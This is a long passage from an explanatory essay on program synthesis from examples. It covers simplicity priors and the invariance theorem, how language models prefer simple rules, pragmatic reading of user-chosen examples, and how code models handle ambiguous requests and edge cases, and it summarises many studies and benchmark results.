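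He seems right about the proof. Its last step requires only that the priors sum to at most one, so it would hold even if a learner gave half of its prior to a single absurd program. But the guarantee applies only when some program in the learner's favoured set passes the tests, and a set of bizarre programs chosen by serial number will almost never contain one that does. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues similarly that a simpler class of hypotheses gives better guarantees, but only relative to that class, so prior knowledge about which classes contain good hypotheses limits how far a learner should push simplicity.

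That leaves the question of whether intended programs are short. In *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, Wolpert (1990) observed that nobody had proved Occam's razor in full generality from first principles. The counting argument from the first section may explain why, since a bias that helps with some functions hurts with others. On his page *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi writes that experience contradicts any hope that the truth is simple. He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's argument that sticking to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence leads to the truth faster, even if the truth turns out to be complicated.

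Preferring the simplest program is easier to justify for spreadsheet tasks than for the laws of nature, because a person thought of the intended program and someone else designed the language with such programs in mind. Natarajan and colleagues' tests support this preference only in part. Choosing the shortest program beat choosing at random, but the ranking learned from data about what users want did better still.

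*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) provides some supporting evidence from a different task. Its system generates programs to predict how people and software agents will act. In two test environments, higher accuracy correlated with shorter programs, although the system did not reward shortness. Accuracy and shortness could have a common cause, such as behaviour that is easy to predict.

### Short in which language?

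A program's length depends on the language. If a language has a built-in command for 5x − 6 that is shorter than x², a learner that prefers the shortest program will pick 5x − 6 when the tests are f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9, since both programs pass. So a critic can say that "simple" only means whatever the language's designer made easy to write.

The standard reply is the *invariance theorem*. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every program f,

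L_A(f) ≤ L_B(f) + c.

The shortest description of a function f in language A is at most a constant longer than its shortest description in language B, because anyone can write an interpreter for B in A and put it in front of the description in B. The constant is roughly the length of that interpreter and is the same for every f, so it matters less as programs and data grow.

Programming by example deals with short programs. If an interpreter for one language takes 2,000 bits to write in another, then under the invariance theorem a program that is 200 bits long in the first language can take up to 2,200 bits in the second. That difference can easily reverse which of two short programs is shorter. The theorem also doesn't cover most domain-specific languages, because they can't express an interpreter. A language for string operations can't express some programs at all, which in effect makes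 them infinitely long.

I think this is a reason to treat the language as part of the prior. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks. A preference for small weights depends on one way of writing the network down, so anyone defending it has to explain why that way is the right one. Flash Fill's designers also had to choose a language, and they gave theirs ready-made patterns for common pieces of text, which shortened the programs that spreadsheet users often want.

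The philosopher Daniel Herrmann described "anti-Occam" algorithms to argue that the mathematics of the theorem does not favour simple hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that these algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi thinks they are well defined but depend, like the original Occam algorithms, on how the learner represents hypotheses.

### Tests that nobody drew at random

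The bound also assumes that the tests are an independent random sample of the inputs that matter. Real users fill in the top rows of a column, and programmers write tests for cases they expect to go wrong. If a program fails on 5% of rows and all of those rows are at the bottom, it passes any number of tests from the top, so (1 − ε)^N no longer gives its chance of passing N tests.

Hand-picked tests may still be better than random ones. A programmer who tests an empty list can catch an error that random lists would almost never reveal. But the user loses the guarantee, because its proof cannot take a good choice of tests into account.

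A different learner has a guarantee that doesn't depend on random draws. It keeps every consistent program and predicts each new output by a vote weighted by the priors. When the user corrects an output, the learner drops the programs that got it wrong. The correct output had no more weight behind it than the winning one, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The intended program is never dropped and keeps its weight of 2^(−200), so the learner makes at most 200 mistakes, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

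This only works if the user notices each mistake, and the vote includes too many programs to compute exactly. A learner that always returns the single shortest consistent program has much weaker protection, because a mistake may eliminate only that one program. Finding the shortest program is often infeasible, as Kearns and Vazirani note, so it matters that Blumer and colleagues' result requires only a nearly shortest one.

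### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

Neural networks may favour simplicity before they see any data. According to work reviewed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the usual ways of building and initialising networks make simple functions relatively likely and complex ones exponentially less likely. Training a language model on huge amounts of text could then strengthen or replace this preference.

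In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this preference directly by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of symbols. Each symbol depended only on the one before it in half of the training sequences, and on the previous three in the other half. A three-symbol rule can imitate any one-symbol rule by ignoring the two earlier symbols, so both kinds of rule fit a sequence generated by a one-symbol rule. Given such a sequence, the trained model made the predictions of the one-symbol rule.

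A second experiment used linear equations with 10 or 20 variables. In the simple tasks, only the first half of the variables affected the answer. When the prompt had fewer examples than variables, but at least half as many, an equation using all the variables and one using only the first half could both fit every example exactly. The two equations gave different answers on new inputs, and the model's answers were much closer to those of the smaller equation.

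The researchers also tested GPT-4, which they had not trained. Each prompt showed labelled strings of five to seven bits. The label could be a copy of the first bit or the majority of three other bits. In the ambiguous prompts, the examples fitted both rules, but the rules gave different labels for the final string. Over 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the copying rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so it was not simply copying the first bit regardless of the examples.

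Deora and colleagues explain the results with Bayes' rule. A complex family contains more possible rules, so each one gets a smaller share of the family's probability. As an invented example, suppose half of all training tasks use one of 4 simple rules and the other half use one of 64 complex rules. Each simple rule then has probability 1/8 and each complex rule 1/128. If one simple rule and one complex rule both fit the examples, the simple rule is 16 times as likely, even though the two families are equally common.

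Under this explanation, the preference depends on training, and another of their experiments supports this. Transformers trained only on the complex kind of sequence kept using the complex statistics when given a simple one, so the architecture alone did not produce the preference.

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) reported earlier evidence in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*. They invented a word, "bnik", and showed a model 20 statements such as "There are 15 apples. Alice has 10 of the apples", each labelled yes or no for whether Alice had "bnik" of them. The model then had to label a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest formula, so "less than 5" counts as one and "between 5 and 10" as three. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for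 Gemma 2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B.

That study shows that 2024 models did better on simple concepts. It doesn't show which rule they would choose when two fit, because a model could do worse on complex concepts just by getting confused.

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, got a less favourable result with a harder task. They built small fictional worlds out of categories, left out some facts, and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. For example, if rats and squirrels are both mammals, the single statement "all rodents are mammals" explains both observations, while "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" use two statements to explain them. An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it exactly matched the missing facts, which were also the simplest explanation.

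With a single missing fact and one level of categories, all the models scored above 80% on both measures. With several missing facts, adding a second level reduced most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%. At four levels, every model in the main comparison still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but very few answers were the simplest. The newer GPT-5.4 and o3 did better and often came close to a perfect weak score on the easier worlds, but their strong scores were noticeably lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

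One common error was to repeat an observation as if it were a hypothesis. Such a statement explains only that observation, so it is equivalent to a lookup table entry.

The *WILT* benchmark (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found something similar when models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing test cases. The models often guessed very unlikely rules, and the best model solved 14 of 50 problems. *WILT* illustrates the difficulty with the rule x < y < z, which agrees almost everywhere with "x < y < z and x is not 12". Some of the failures came from poorly chosen test cases, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about simplicity than Sun and Saparov's experiment.

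These findings conflict less than they seem. Deora and colleagues' models had to choose between two kinds of rule that they had seen in training or, in GPT-4's case, could easily recognise. They only had to predict the next symbol or label. Sun and Saparov's models had to find a short explanation among a great many and write it out. A model can favour short explanations and still fail to find one, just as a search for the shortest program can run out of time. The widening gap in larger worlds fits this account.

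Training probably matters as well. Sun and Saparov tried putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In the larger worlds, examples from worlds of the same size raised the share of simplest answers, but examples from the smallest worlds made no significant difference. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their problems also raised its strong accuracy, by 11 percentage points in the smallest worlds but only 1.5 in the largest. Asking a model to choose between the short and the long explanation would help show whether it lacks a preference for the short one or fails to find it.

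None of these experiments asked for a Python program that passes a set of tests, where a model's measure of simplicity may differ from length. A model's probability for a program can be converted to a description length, so that a program with probability 2^(−200) counts as 200 bits. On that scale, a long but familiar program can be "shorter" than a brief but odd one. The Occam bound still holds if the probabilities are fixed before anyone draws the tests, even if they are inaccurate. Chan and Cotterell found that they were inaccurate for all six models they tested on 1,114 Python functions. They grouped each model's proposed programs by behaviour, and the most probable group was correct far less often than its probability implied.

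A system could sample many programs and return the shortest one that passes the tests, instead of leaving the choice to the model. But with three tests and the lengths in the example above, it will return a lookup table if one is among the samples.

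## What the choice of examples reveals about intent

The learners described so far use examples only to rule programs out. But users choose their examples in order to be understood, so the choice is itself evidence about what they want.

*Showing versus Doing* illustrates this with two ways of teaching someone what even numbers are. Someone who drew three even numbers at random, with replacement, would be as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. They are very different as lessons, because a beginner who saw only 2, 2, 2 would probably conclude that "even" means "the number 2".

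People seem to know this when they teach. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked about 40 people to teach a friend four text patterns, such as "text inside square brackets", by listing strings that do and don't match. Participants often made a non-matching string by slightly editing a matching one, as in "[dog]" and "dog", which shows where the boundary lies. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people taught the position of a rectangle by marking points near its corners. Learners did well with these points, but worse when the experimenters told them the points were random.

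### From one example to a guess

Suppose a user wants a program that checks phone numbers, and gives one example, x₁: the program should accept 555-0142. Program A accepts seven digits with or without the hyphen, while program B requires the hyphen. The user could also have given the example x₂, that the program should accept 5550142. Program A fits both examples, while program B fits only x₁.

A *literal learner* checks only whether each program is consistent with the example. If it has no prior preference, it gives each program a probability of 1/2 after seeing x₁. A *pragmatic learner* also considers why the user gave this example and not another. The usual method comes from Rational Speech Acts, a model of conversation that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. It treats the user as a speaker and the learner as a listener, and the calculation has three steps.

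1. Work out what a literal learner would guess. Given x₁, it gives A and B 1/2 each. Given x₂, it is certain of A.
2. Assume that the speaker shows each example with a probability proportional to the literal learner's chance of then guessing correctly. For a speaker who means A, x₁ has weight 1/2 and x₂ has weight 1, so the speaker shows x₁ with probability (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. A speaker who means B can only show x₁, so the probability is 1.
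3. Apply Bayes' rule. Given x₁, the pragmatic learner gives B a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

In other words, a user who wanted to allow both formats would probably have shown the number without a hyphen.

Part of the shift from 1/2 to 3/4 does not require a helpful user. The correct probability depends on where the example came from:

| Origin of the example | Chance of x₁ if A is meant | Chance of x₁ if B is meant | Probability of B |
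|---|---|---|---|
| Someone picked one of the two numbers blindly and recorded whether the intended program accepts it | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Someone picked at random from the numbers that the intended program accepts | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The user chose the example to help a literal learner | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 |

The result also depends on which examples the user could have given. If the user can also list numbers to reject, someone who means B can list 5550142, which identifies B. The chance that the user gives x₁ is then 1/3 for both programs, so the pragmatic learner again assigns each a probability of 1/2.

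Ordinary tests work like this, since every input has some correct output. For example, x², 5x − 6 and the lookup table all pass f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9. Suppose the user could have tested any of the six inputs in the first section's table. Whether the user means x² or the lookup table, three of those inputs (1, 4 and 10) would each identify the program, one (0) would leave two candidates, and two (2 and 3) would leave all three. The pragmatic learner therefore gives x² and the lookup table the same probability, and any preference for x² has to come from the prior.

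### Experiments with people

*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a 7 × 7 grid. Each program drew one of 17,976 patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a background of pebbles. An example was one symbol in one cell. The 48 participants tried to convey ten patterns to each of two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, which showed their best guess after every symbol.

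Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to communicate with. Some reported that the pragmatic robot could infer a pattern's size from opposite corners, whereas with the literal robot they had to place pebbles around the outside.

A smaller game in the same paper shows where this ability comes from. The program fills an unbroken stretch of a row of four cells, and the user marks cells 2 and 3 as filled. The stretches 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4 all fit, so a literal learner gives each a probability of 25%. The pragmatic learner gives them about 31%, 28%, 21% and 19%, in that order. The stretch the user marked exactly leads only narrowly, but that is enough for a system that displays only its top guess.

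Unlike the rankings that Singh and Gulwani learned from past tasks, this method needs no data about users, but its advantage over a ranking may be modest. With a simulated speaker, the pragmatic learner needed 3.34 symbols on average, compared with 3.80 for a simple hand-written ranking that preferred patterns with fewer animals. This comparison should favour the pragmatic learner, because its calculation assumes the same speaker that was simulated.

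Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, repeated the comparison with 350 patterns for strings of 0s and 1s. Half of the 30 participants could give only matching strings, and the other half could also give non-matching ones. Each participant tried to convey four patterns to both learners.

| Strings allowed | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
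|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 29 of 60 patterns conveyed | 57 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching | 58 of 60 | 59 of 60 |

Success rates with the pragmatic and literal learners differed greatly only when participants could not say what the pattern should reject. Even when participants could say this, they needed fewer examples with the pragmatic learner. Across both conditions, the median was two examples with the pragmatic learner and five with the literal learner.

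A preference for short programs would have been useless with only matching strings as examples. The shortest pattern in the language accepts every string of 0s and 1s, so a learner with that preference would always return it. The researchers therefore had the literal learner choose at random among the consistent patterns. Choosing at random makes it a weak baseline, and its 29 successes don't show how a learner with a well-tuned ranking would have done.

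### Making the calculation fast enough

The exact calculation covers every program and every possible example, and its running time grows with the square of the number of programs. In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) run it in advance on simulated conversations and compress the results into a single ranking of all programs. When a user gives examples, the system only has to return the highest-ranked program consistent with them.

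If the user gives a single example, this compression loses nothing. A literal learner gives equal probability to every program that fits the example, so the example has the same weight whichever of those programs the speaker means. The chance that the speaker shows it then depends only on the total weight of all the examples that fit the intended program. In the phone case, the total is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 for A and 1/2 for B, so B is three times as probable as A whenever both fit. The paper proves that such a ranking always exists for one example, even if the speaker and listener reason about each other through many more steps.

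When a user gives several examples, the order in which a learner ranks two programs can depend on which examples they gave, and no single ranking can reproduce that. To measure the loss from using a single ranking, the researchers replayed examples that people had given to exact pragmatic learners in the two earlier studies. They built one ranking by repeatedly swapping pairs of programs in a list, and another by training a small neural network to score programs.

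| Learner | Grid patterns conveyed | Text patterns conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 15% | 13% |
| Ranking built by swaps | 50% | 68% |
| Ranking from a neural network | 87% | 28% |
| Exact pragmatic | 92% | 82% |

In each domain, one of the two rankings came fairly close to the exact learner and ran over 100 times faster, but neither ranking did well in both domains. The replay favours the exact learner because people had adjusted their examples in response to its guesses. A live test with eight people used 3,500 text patterns, too many for the exact learner to run interactively. Participants conveyed 94% of patterns to the swap-built ranking and 66% to a literal learner.

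This approach still needs a list of all programs. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, avoid this by training two neural networks, one that writes examples for a program and one that guesses the program from examples. Both first learn from randomly generated pairs of programs and examples. In each later round, the first network proposes several examples for a program, and the second proposes rival programs. The researchers apply the speaker calculation to this small sample, keep the example that best identifies the program, and train both networks on the results.

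Eleven people then tried to convey realistic text patterns, using up to ten examples for each. They succeeded for 66% of patterns with the pragmatically trained network and 43% with the network trained only on random examples. A third network, fine-tuned on 400 sets of examples written by people, reached 59%. The gap between 66% and 59% could be due to chance, but the pragmatic network did at least as well with far fewer human-written sets. The researchers used only 40, to choose the best training round.

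One participant typed a 4 followed by a long run of As. The network trained on random examples guessed "4, then at least one A", while the pragmatic network correctly guessed "4, then at least two As". Vaduguru and colleagues explain that a user who wanted to accept "4A" would have given it as an example.

More recent work applies the same reasoning to requests in words. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, sample ten programs from a code model, then have the model describe what each one does. These descriptions stand in for other requests the user could have made. A program scores well if the user's actual request picks it out more clearly than the other programs, and it remains plausible under the other descriptions.

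This method was the most accurate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama-3-70B on the HumanEval+ benchmark, for instance, it chose a correct program 60.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the next-best method. It took 3.16 seconds per problem in one timing test, compared with 0.22 seconds for ranking programs by the model's own probabilities. An earlier attempt with spreadsheet formulas, *SpreadNaLa* (2024), was less successful: even the best of several pragmatic methods often produced formulas that differed from the ones people had written.

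It is less clear whether language models read examples pragmatically without such help. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with o1-mini on a game in which the player infers a set of numbers from a few of its members. The model needed several examples and relied heavily on explicit rules, whereas people also generalised by similarity. But a learner can need more examples for many reasons besides a failure to read them pragmatically, and o1-mini is now an old model.

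### Tests written for other reasons

All of this assumes that the user chose the examples to teach the learner. But programmers often write tests for other reasons. A regression test, for example, is meant to catch an old bug if it returns. Some tools also generate test inputs automatically.

Suppose program A is correct, so phone numbers may come with or without a hyphen. Hyphens once caused a crash, so a programmer added three tests, each checking that the program accepts a hyphenated number. A pragmatic learner that considers only examples of accepted numbers treats each test as another x₁, which triples the odds in favour of program B. After three tests, the odds are 27 to 1, and the learner is 96% sure that the hyphen is compulsory. But the programmer chose hyphenated numbers because of the crash, so the tests are no evidence for B over A. A literal learner would have stayed at 1/2 and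 used its prior to choose.

A pragmatic learner also draws conclusions from what the examples leave out. In an example from Vaduguru and colleagues, a user shows that a pattern should match "ab". The learner can discount patterns that allow an optional c at the end, since a user who wanted to allow the c would probably have given an example with it. This inference is much weaker with randomly generated tests, which can miss a special case that affects only a few inputs.

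Mistakes in the tests may also do more harm to a learner that assumes the tests were chosen to help it. Ouyang and Frank suggest this about mislabelled examples, and their participants mislabelled 6.6% of strings.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to read a teacher literally or to read someone who isn't teaching as a teacher. They proved that a literal learner with a teacher always does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with someone who isn't teaching. If the person isn't teaching, a literal learner has the right model of them, so a pragmatic learner cannot do better. If the person then starts teaching in a way that suits the literal learner, the literal learner does at least as well as before. The paper studied robots that infer a person's goal from demonstrations, but the proof covers any task in which the learner and the person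 share the same payoff.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of learner on data from 60 people, who walked through a grid in which stepping on some tile colours lost them points. One group knew that another person would learn from their path. Even with this group, the literal learner identified the penalised colours slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though the difference was not significant. They found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the pragmatic learner more than the literal one. Having the pragmatic learner estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

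This seems to conflict with the grid and text-pattern experiments, where pragmatic learners clearly outperformed literal ones. A likely reason is that participants in those experiments saw a new guess after each example and could learn what the system would infer, while the people in Milli and Dragan's data gave their demonstrations without seeing any guesses. I therefore think a system should read examples pragmatically when a user types them into a request and can correct the result, and literally when they come from an existing test suite. When the system picks the inputs itself, as in Chan and Cotterell's method, the user has made no choice to interpret, so the learner checks each answer only for consistency.

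## How code models fill in what a request leaves open

A code model's token probabilities come largely from training on existing code, so it tends to write what programmers have usually written in similar places. This tendency is its prior, which nobody designed for the user's task. The model has no separate step for scoring candidate programs, as Flash Fill does, or for calculating which examples a user would have chosen, as a pragmatic learner does.

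The prompt shifts a model's prior over programs. The single test f(2) = 4 fits both doubling and squaring, but a model completing a function called `double` will almost certainly write 2x, and one completing a function called `square` will write x². *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such names help. Models had to infer 1,114 Python functions, the same ones Chan and Cotterell used, from examples. Each model attempted every task twice, once with the function's real name, such as `is_palindrome`, and once with the name `solution`. All 18 models did better with the real names. The success rate of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 52.7% to 59.5%, and that of GPT-4o rose from 28.7% to 37.8%.

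A name can also mislead. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that misleading names lowered the quality of models' answers and pushed the answers towards what the names suggested. When the researchers replaced one name at a time and asked models to summarise the code, replacing the function's name harmed the summaries most. Most of this evidence concerns reading code, but a model that writes code also has to interpret the names in its prompt.

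Examples in a prompt constrain a code model less than they constrain Flash Fill, which discards every program that contradicts an example. The model treats examples as more text, so they make some programs more likely without ruling any out. In CodeARC, the first program that o3-mini wrote fitted all ten supplied examples in only 67.6% of cases. A system that needs a program consistent with the examples therefore has to run what the model writes and discard the programs that fail.

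### The likeliest text and the likeliest behaviour

A code model assigns probabilities to program texts, but users care about behaviour, and many texts behave identically, such as two that differ only in a variable's name. Chan and Cotterell therefore add up the probabilities of all texts that give the same outputs, much as Ellis and Gulwani's system did for spreadsheet columns.

The sum can reverse the order. Take the request to remove duplicates from a list again, and suppose that a model gives these invented probabilities to its possible answers:

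| Program text | Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(items))` | [1, 2, 3] | 30% |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | [3, 1, 2] | 25% |
| A loop that records the items seen so far | [3, 1, 2] | 20% |
| A loop that checks the list built so far | [3, 1, 2] | 15% |
| Everything else | Various | 10% |

The most probable program text sorts the list, but programs that keep the items in order of first appearance have a combined probability of 60%. A system that returns the most probable text would therefore sort, while one that samples a program according to these probabilities would usually keep the order.

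Nobody can list every text, but a system can estimate the sums from samples. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The system samples many programs, runs them all on the same inputs, and groups those with identical results. A group's estimated probability is its share of the samples. *Semantic Voting* (2026) then picks the largest group, where possible leaving out groups whose programs crash. It uses length only to choose within that group, returning the shortest program.

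Strict grouping can let a wrong program win when several good programs treat one odd input differently, because the good programs end up in separate groups. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that instead returns the program that agrees most with all the others, counting partial agreement. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this method reached over 40% accuracy from 32 samples, while a stricter vote barely improved on no voting.

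The grouping also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. If they are all positive, x² and x·|x| fall into the same group, although they give 9 and −9 for an input of −3. The largest group only shows what the model is most likely to write, which is a poor guide when its probabilities are as inaccurate as those Chan and Cotterell measured.

### Scores on programming by example

*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) was the first thorough test of language models on this problem. Its system sampled programs, discarded those that contradicted the examples, and returned one of the rest at random. Models without special training did badly, so Li and Ellis trained DeepSeekCoder, an open code model, to infer a program from its inputs and outputs. To create the training data, they wrote or borrowed a small set of problems for each kind of task, prompted a language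 model to produce many similar programs and inputs, and ran those programs to get the outputs.

On text editing, the larger version returned a program that passed every held-out test for 82% of problems, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. At least one of its samples was correct for 88% of problems. Picking at random among the consistent samples was therefore only six percentage points worse than always picking a correct one when it existed, so most of the consistent programs the model sampled for those problems were already correct.

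The trained model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of samples, which took a few minutes per problem. The length of the correct program was a poor predictor of how many samples the model needed. The probability the model assigned to that program after reading the examples was a better predictor, so even a long program could be easy to find if the model gave it a high probability.

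General-purpose languages also allowed solutions that Flash Fill's language excludes. Given "NY" → "New York" and two similar examples, the model wrote a lookup table of states that included Alabama, which was in none of the examples. The table generalises because its entries come from the model's knowledge of the world rather than from the tests.

The prior also works best on the kind of task the model was trained on. A smaller version scored 76% on a difficult set of text-editing problems after training on problems from the same set, but 59% after training on an easier set. Training the model on its own successes at the new tasks recovered some of the loss.

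Choosing among consistent programs was a much bigger problem in CodeARC. o3-mini's first program passed all ten examples for 1,506 of 2,228 problems (counting the named and unnamed versions separately), but only 866 of those programs were correct when a testing tool searched for inputs on which they differed from the intended function. So about 43% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. CodeARC's functions range from beginners' exercises to competition problems, and o3-mini wasn't trained on a matching set. These differences probably explain much of the contrast with Li and Ellis's six points.

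After that first attempt, models could query the outputs of up to 20 more inputs and submit two programs for checking. Even then, the best score on the unnamed version was o3-mini's 52.7%. In Chan and Cotterell's more recent runs of the same procedure, six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 11% and 30%. All these models are small or old, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current models perform.

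Zhang and Park (2025), in *PBE Meets LLM*, tested GPT-4o on rearranging tables. The model saw one input table and the desired output, wrote a function, and then had to transform a new table. The score gives partial credit for rows that are partly right.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prose (search in a restricted language) | 0.473 |
| Foofah (search in a restricted language) | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.797 |
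| Foofah first, then GPT-4o with several attempts | 0.863 |

The two search systems had low averages because each did well mainly on the kinds of tasks it was designed for. Prose scored 0.949 on its own collection and below 0.3 on the other four. GPT-4o did reasonably well on both kinds, and it could also handle tasks that can't be solved by rearranging cells, such as converting language names to their standard codes.

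Zhang and Park report that GPT-4o failed 87% of the test cases with ambiguous examples. In one task, each row held an item number, a second number and an amount, and the output listed the amounts in a single row. The second numbers in the example were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o's program used them as the amounts' positions in the output. Both this program and the intended one fitted the example, but GPT-4o's program crashed on a new table with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 in that column. If the column had held the months of the year, placing the amounts by number might well have been what the user wanted.

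*DatalogBench* (2026), a more recent study, tested six models on turning requests in words into queries in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from logical rules. With no example, the models got 53% to 55% right on average, depending on how the request described the data, and about a fifth of their queries ran but computed the wrong thing. Adding one input-output example raised the average by about six or seven points. Claude Opus 5 did best, getting 75.7% right with one example. Systems that searched for a query using examples alone reached at most 36.0%.

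### Requests with two readings

Written descriptions can be as ambiguous as examples. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Orchid to measure the effects of this ambiguity. They started with 1,304 programming tasks from two existing benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench, each with a clear description and tests. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote every description in four ways. One version had a word with two meanings, another an ambiguous sentence structure, a third a phrase open to two interpretations, and the fourth left out a detail. People checked 1,312 of the 5,216 rewritten descriptions.

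In one rewritten task, the function must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list while preserving the order. For [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5], a program that keeps one copy of each number returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and a program that drops every number that appears more than once returns [1, 3, 5].

Six models wrote five programs for each description, and the programs were checked against the original tests. Ambiguity lowered the share that passed by 7.22 percentage points on average, or by about 4 points when GPT-4 is excluded. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4's score fell by 27 to 32 points for every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. A drop that large and uniform may have some other cause, such as the format of GPT-4's answers.

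A failed test in Orchid also doesn't mean that the model chose badly. One original task asks for the product of a number's odd digits, and the vague version asks for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the tests expect 15, but a program that follows the vague request multiplies all four digits and returns 180. Almost any programmer would have read the request the same way. The benchmark measures how often a model's choice matches what a particular user intended, and some requests leave out a detail that nobody could have guessed.

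Disagreement between samples is a more direct sign that a request leaves something open. Yang and colleagues counted two programs as conflicting if their results differed on at least one test. On the HumanEval+ tasks, the share of conflicting pairs from GPT-4 rose from 14% for clear requests to 28% for ambiguous ones. For Qwen-2.5-Coder it rose from 6% to 22%. On the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, programs from different models conflicted far more often, but the share rose only from 51% to 57%. Most of that conflict must come from ordinary errors, since the share was already 51% for clear requests.

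Even with ambiguous requests, 72% of GPT-4's pairs of samples gave the same results on every test. Sampling reveals an ambiguity only when the model's prior is split between readings. If a model nearly always multiplies all the digits, ten samples will all agree, and the user won't see that the request had another reading.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether each description was ambiguous. Most models answered yes very often. Claude 3.5 flagged between 94% and 100% of the ambiguous descriptions, depending on the task set and type of ambiguity, but only about half of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. Each comparison had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, so a model that always answered "ambiguous" would have done about as well. GPT-4 was slightly more selective. For words with two meanings in the HumanEval+ tasks, it flagged 79% of the ambiguous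 descriptions and, given its precision of 55%, about 64% of the clear ones.

The models were also better at flagging an ambiguous request than at explaining the ambiguity. In the hand-checked BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the descriptions with ambiguous sentence structure but offered plausible interpretations for only 17%. The six models date from March 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may do better.

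### Edge cases that the request left out

A request can have one obvious reading for ordinary inputs without specifying how to handle unusual ones. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) wrote short requests of this kind for small Python functions, along with a full list of rules that the models writing the code did not see.

One request was for a function, `split_money`, that divides a sum in cents into n nearly equal parts. A typical draft correctly split 100 cents three ways into 34, 33 and 33. With 10 cents and no recipients, it returned an empty list, although the rules require an error. The 10 cents are lost, and the calling program continues with no sign of a problem.

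Another function, `paginate`, returns one page of a list. The model's draft calculated where the page starts and ends and cut out that part of the list, with no checks. With the list [1, 2, 3] and two items per page, it behaves as follows:

| Page requested | Draft returns | Rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 2 | [3] | [3] |
| 3 | [] | [] |
| 0 | [] | An error |
| −1 | [1] | An error |

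The last row comes from a quirk of Python, which counts negative positions from the end of a list.

For the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts for each of eight such tasks. All six drafts were wrong on five of the tasks and correct on the other three, so 30 of the 48 drafts were wrong. Voting among the drafts would not have helped with those five tasks, because none of their drafts was correct.

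The researchers then had Sonnet 4.6 write tests, without seeing the drafts, and varied what it was given.

| Information and instructions for the test writer | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 of 30 |
| Request only, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| Request, with an instruction to list the required behaviours first | 2 of 30 |
| Request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
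| Request and all the rules in one paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| Request and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

When given only the request, Sonnet wrote no tests that expected an error, probably because it had the same information as the model that wrote the program. The request described ordinary inputs, so Sonnet was most likely to test those. Doubling the number of tests mostly added more tests of ordinary inputs. A rule such as "raise an error if n is less than 1" directly specifies the inputs these tests missed.

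The rule also supplies the expected output. Without it, a test writer who thinks of trying `split_money` with no recipients still has to decide whether an empty list is right, and the request doesn't settle it. The tests Sonnet wrote with the edge-case instruction caught 7 of 24 faulty drafts. When the researchers also showed Sonnet the faulty code, those tests caught none, because their expected outputs matched whatever the code did. Tests based on the rules caught all 24 either way.

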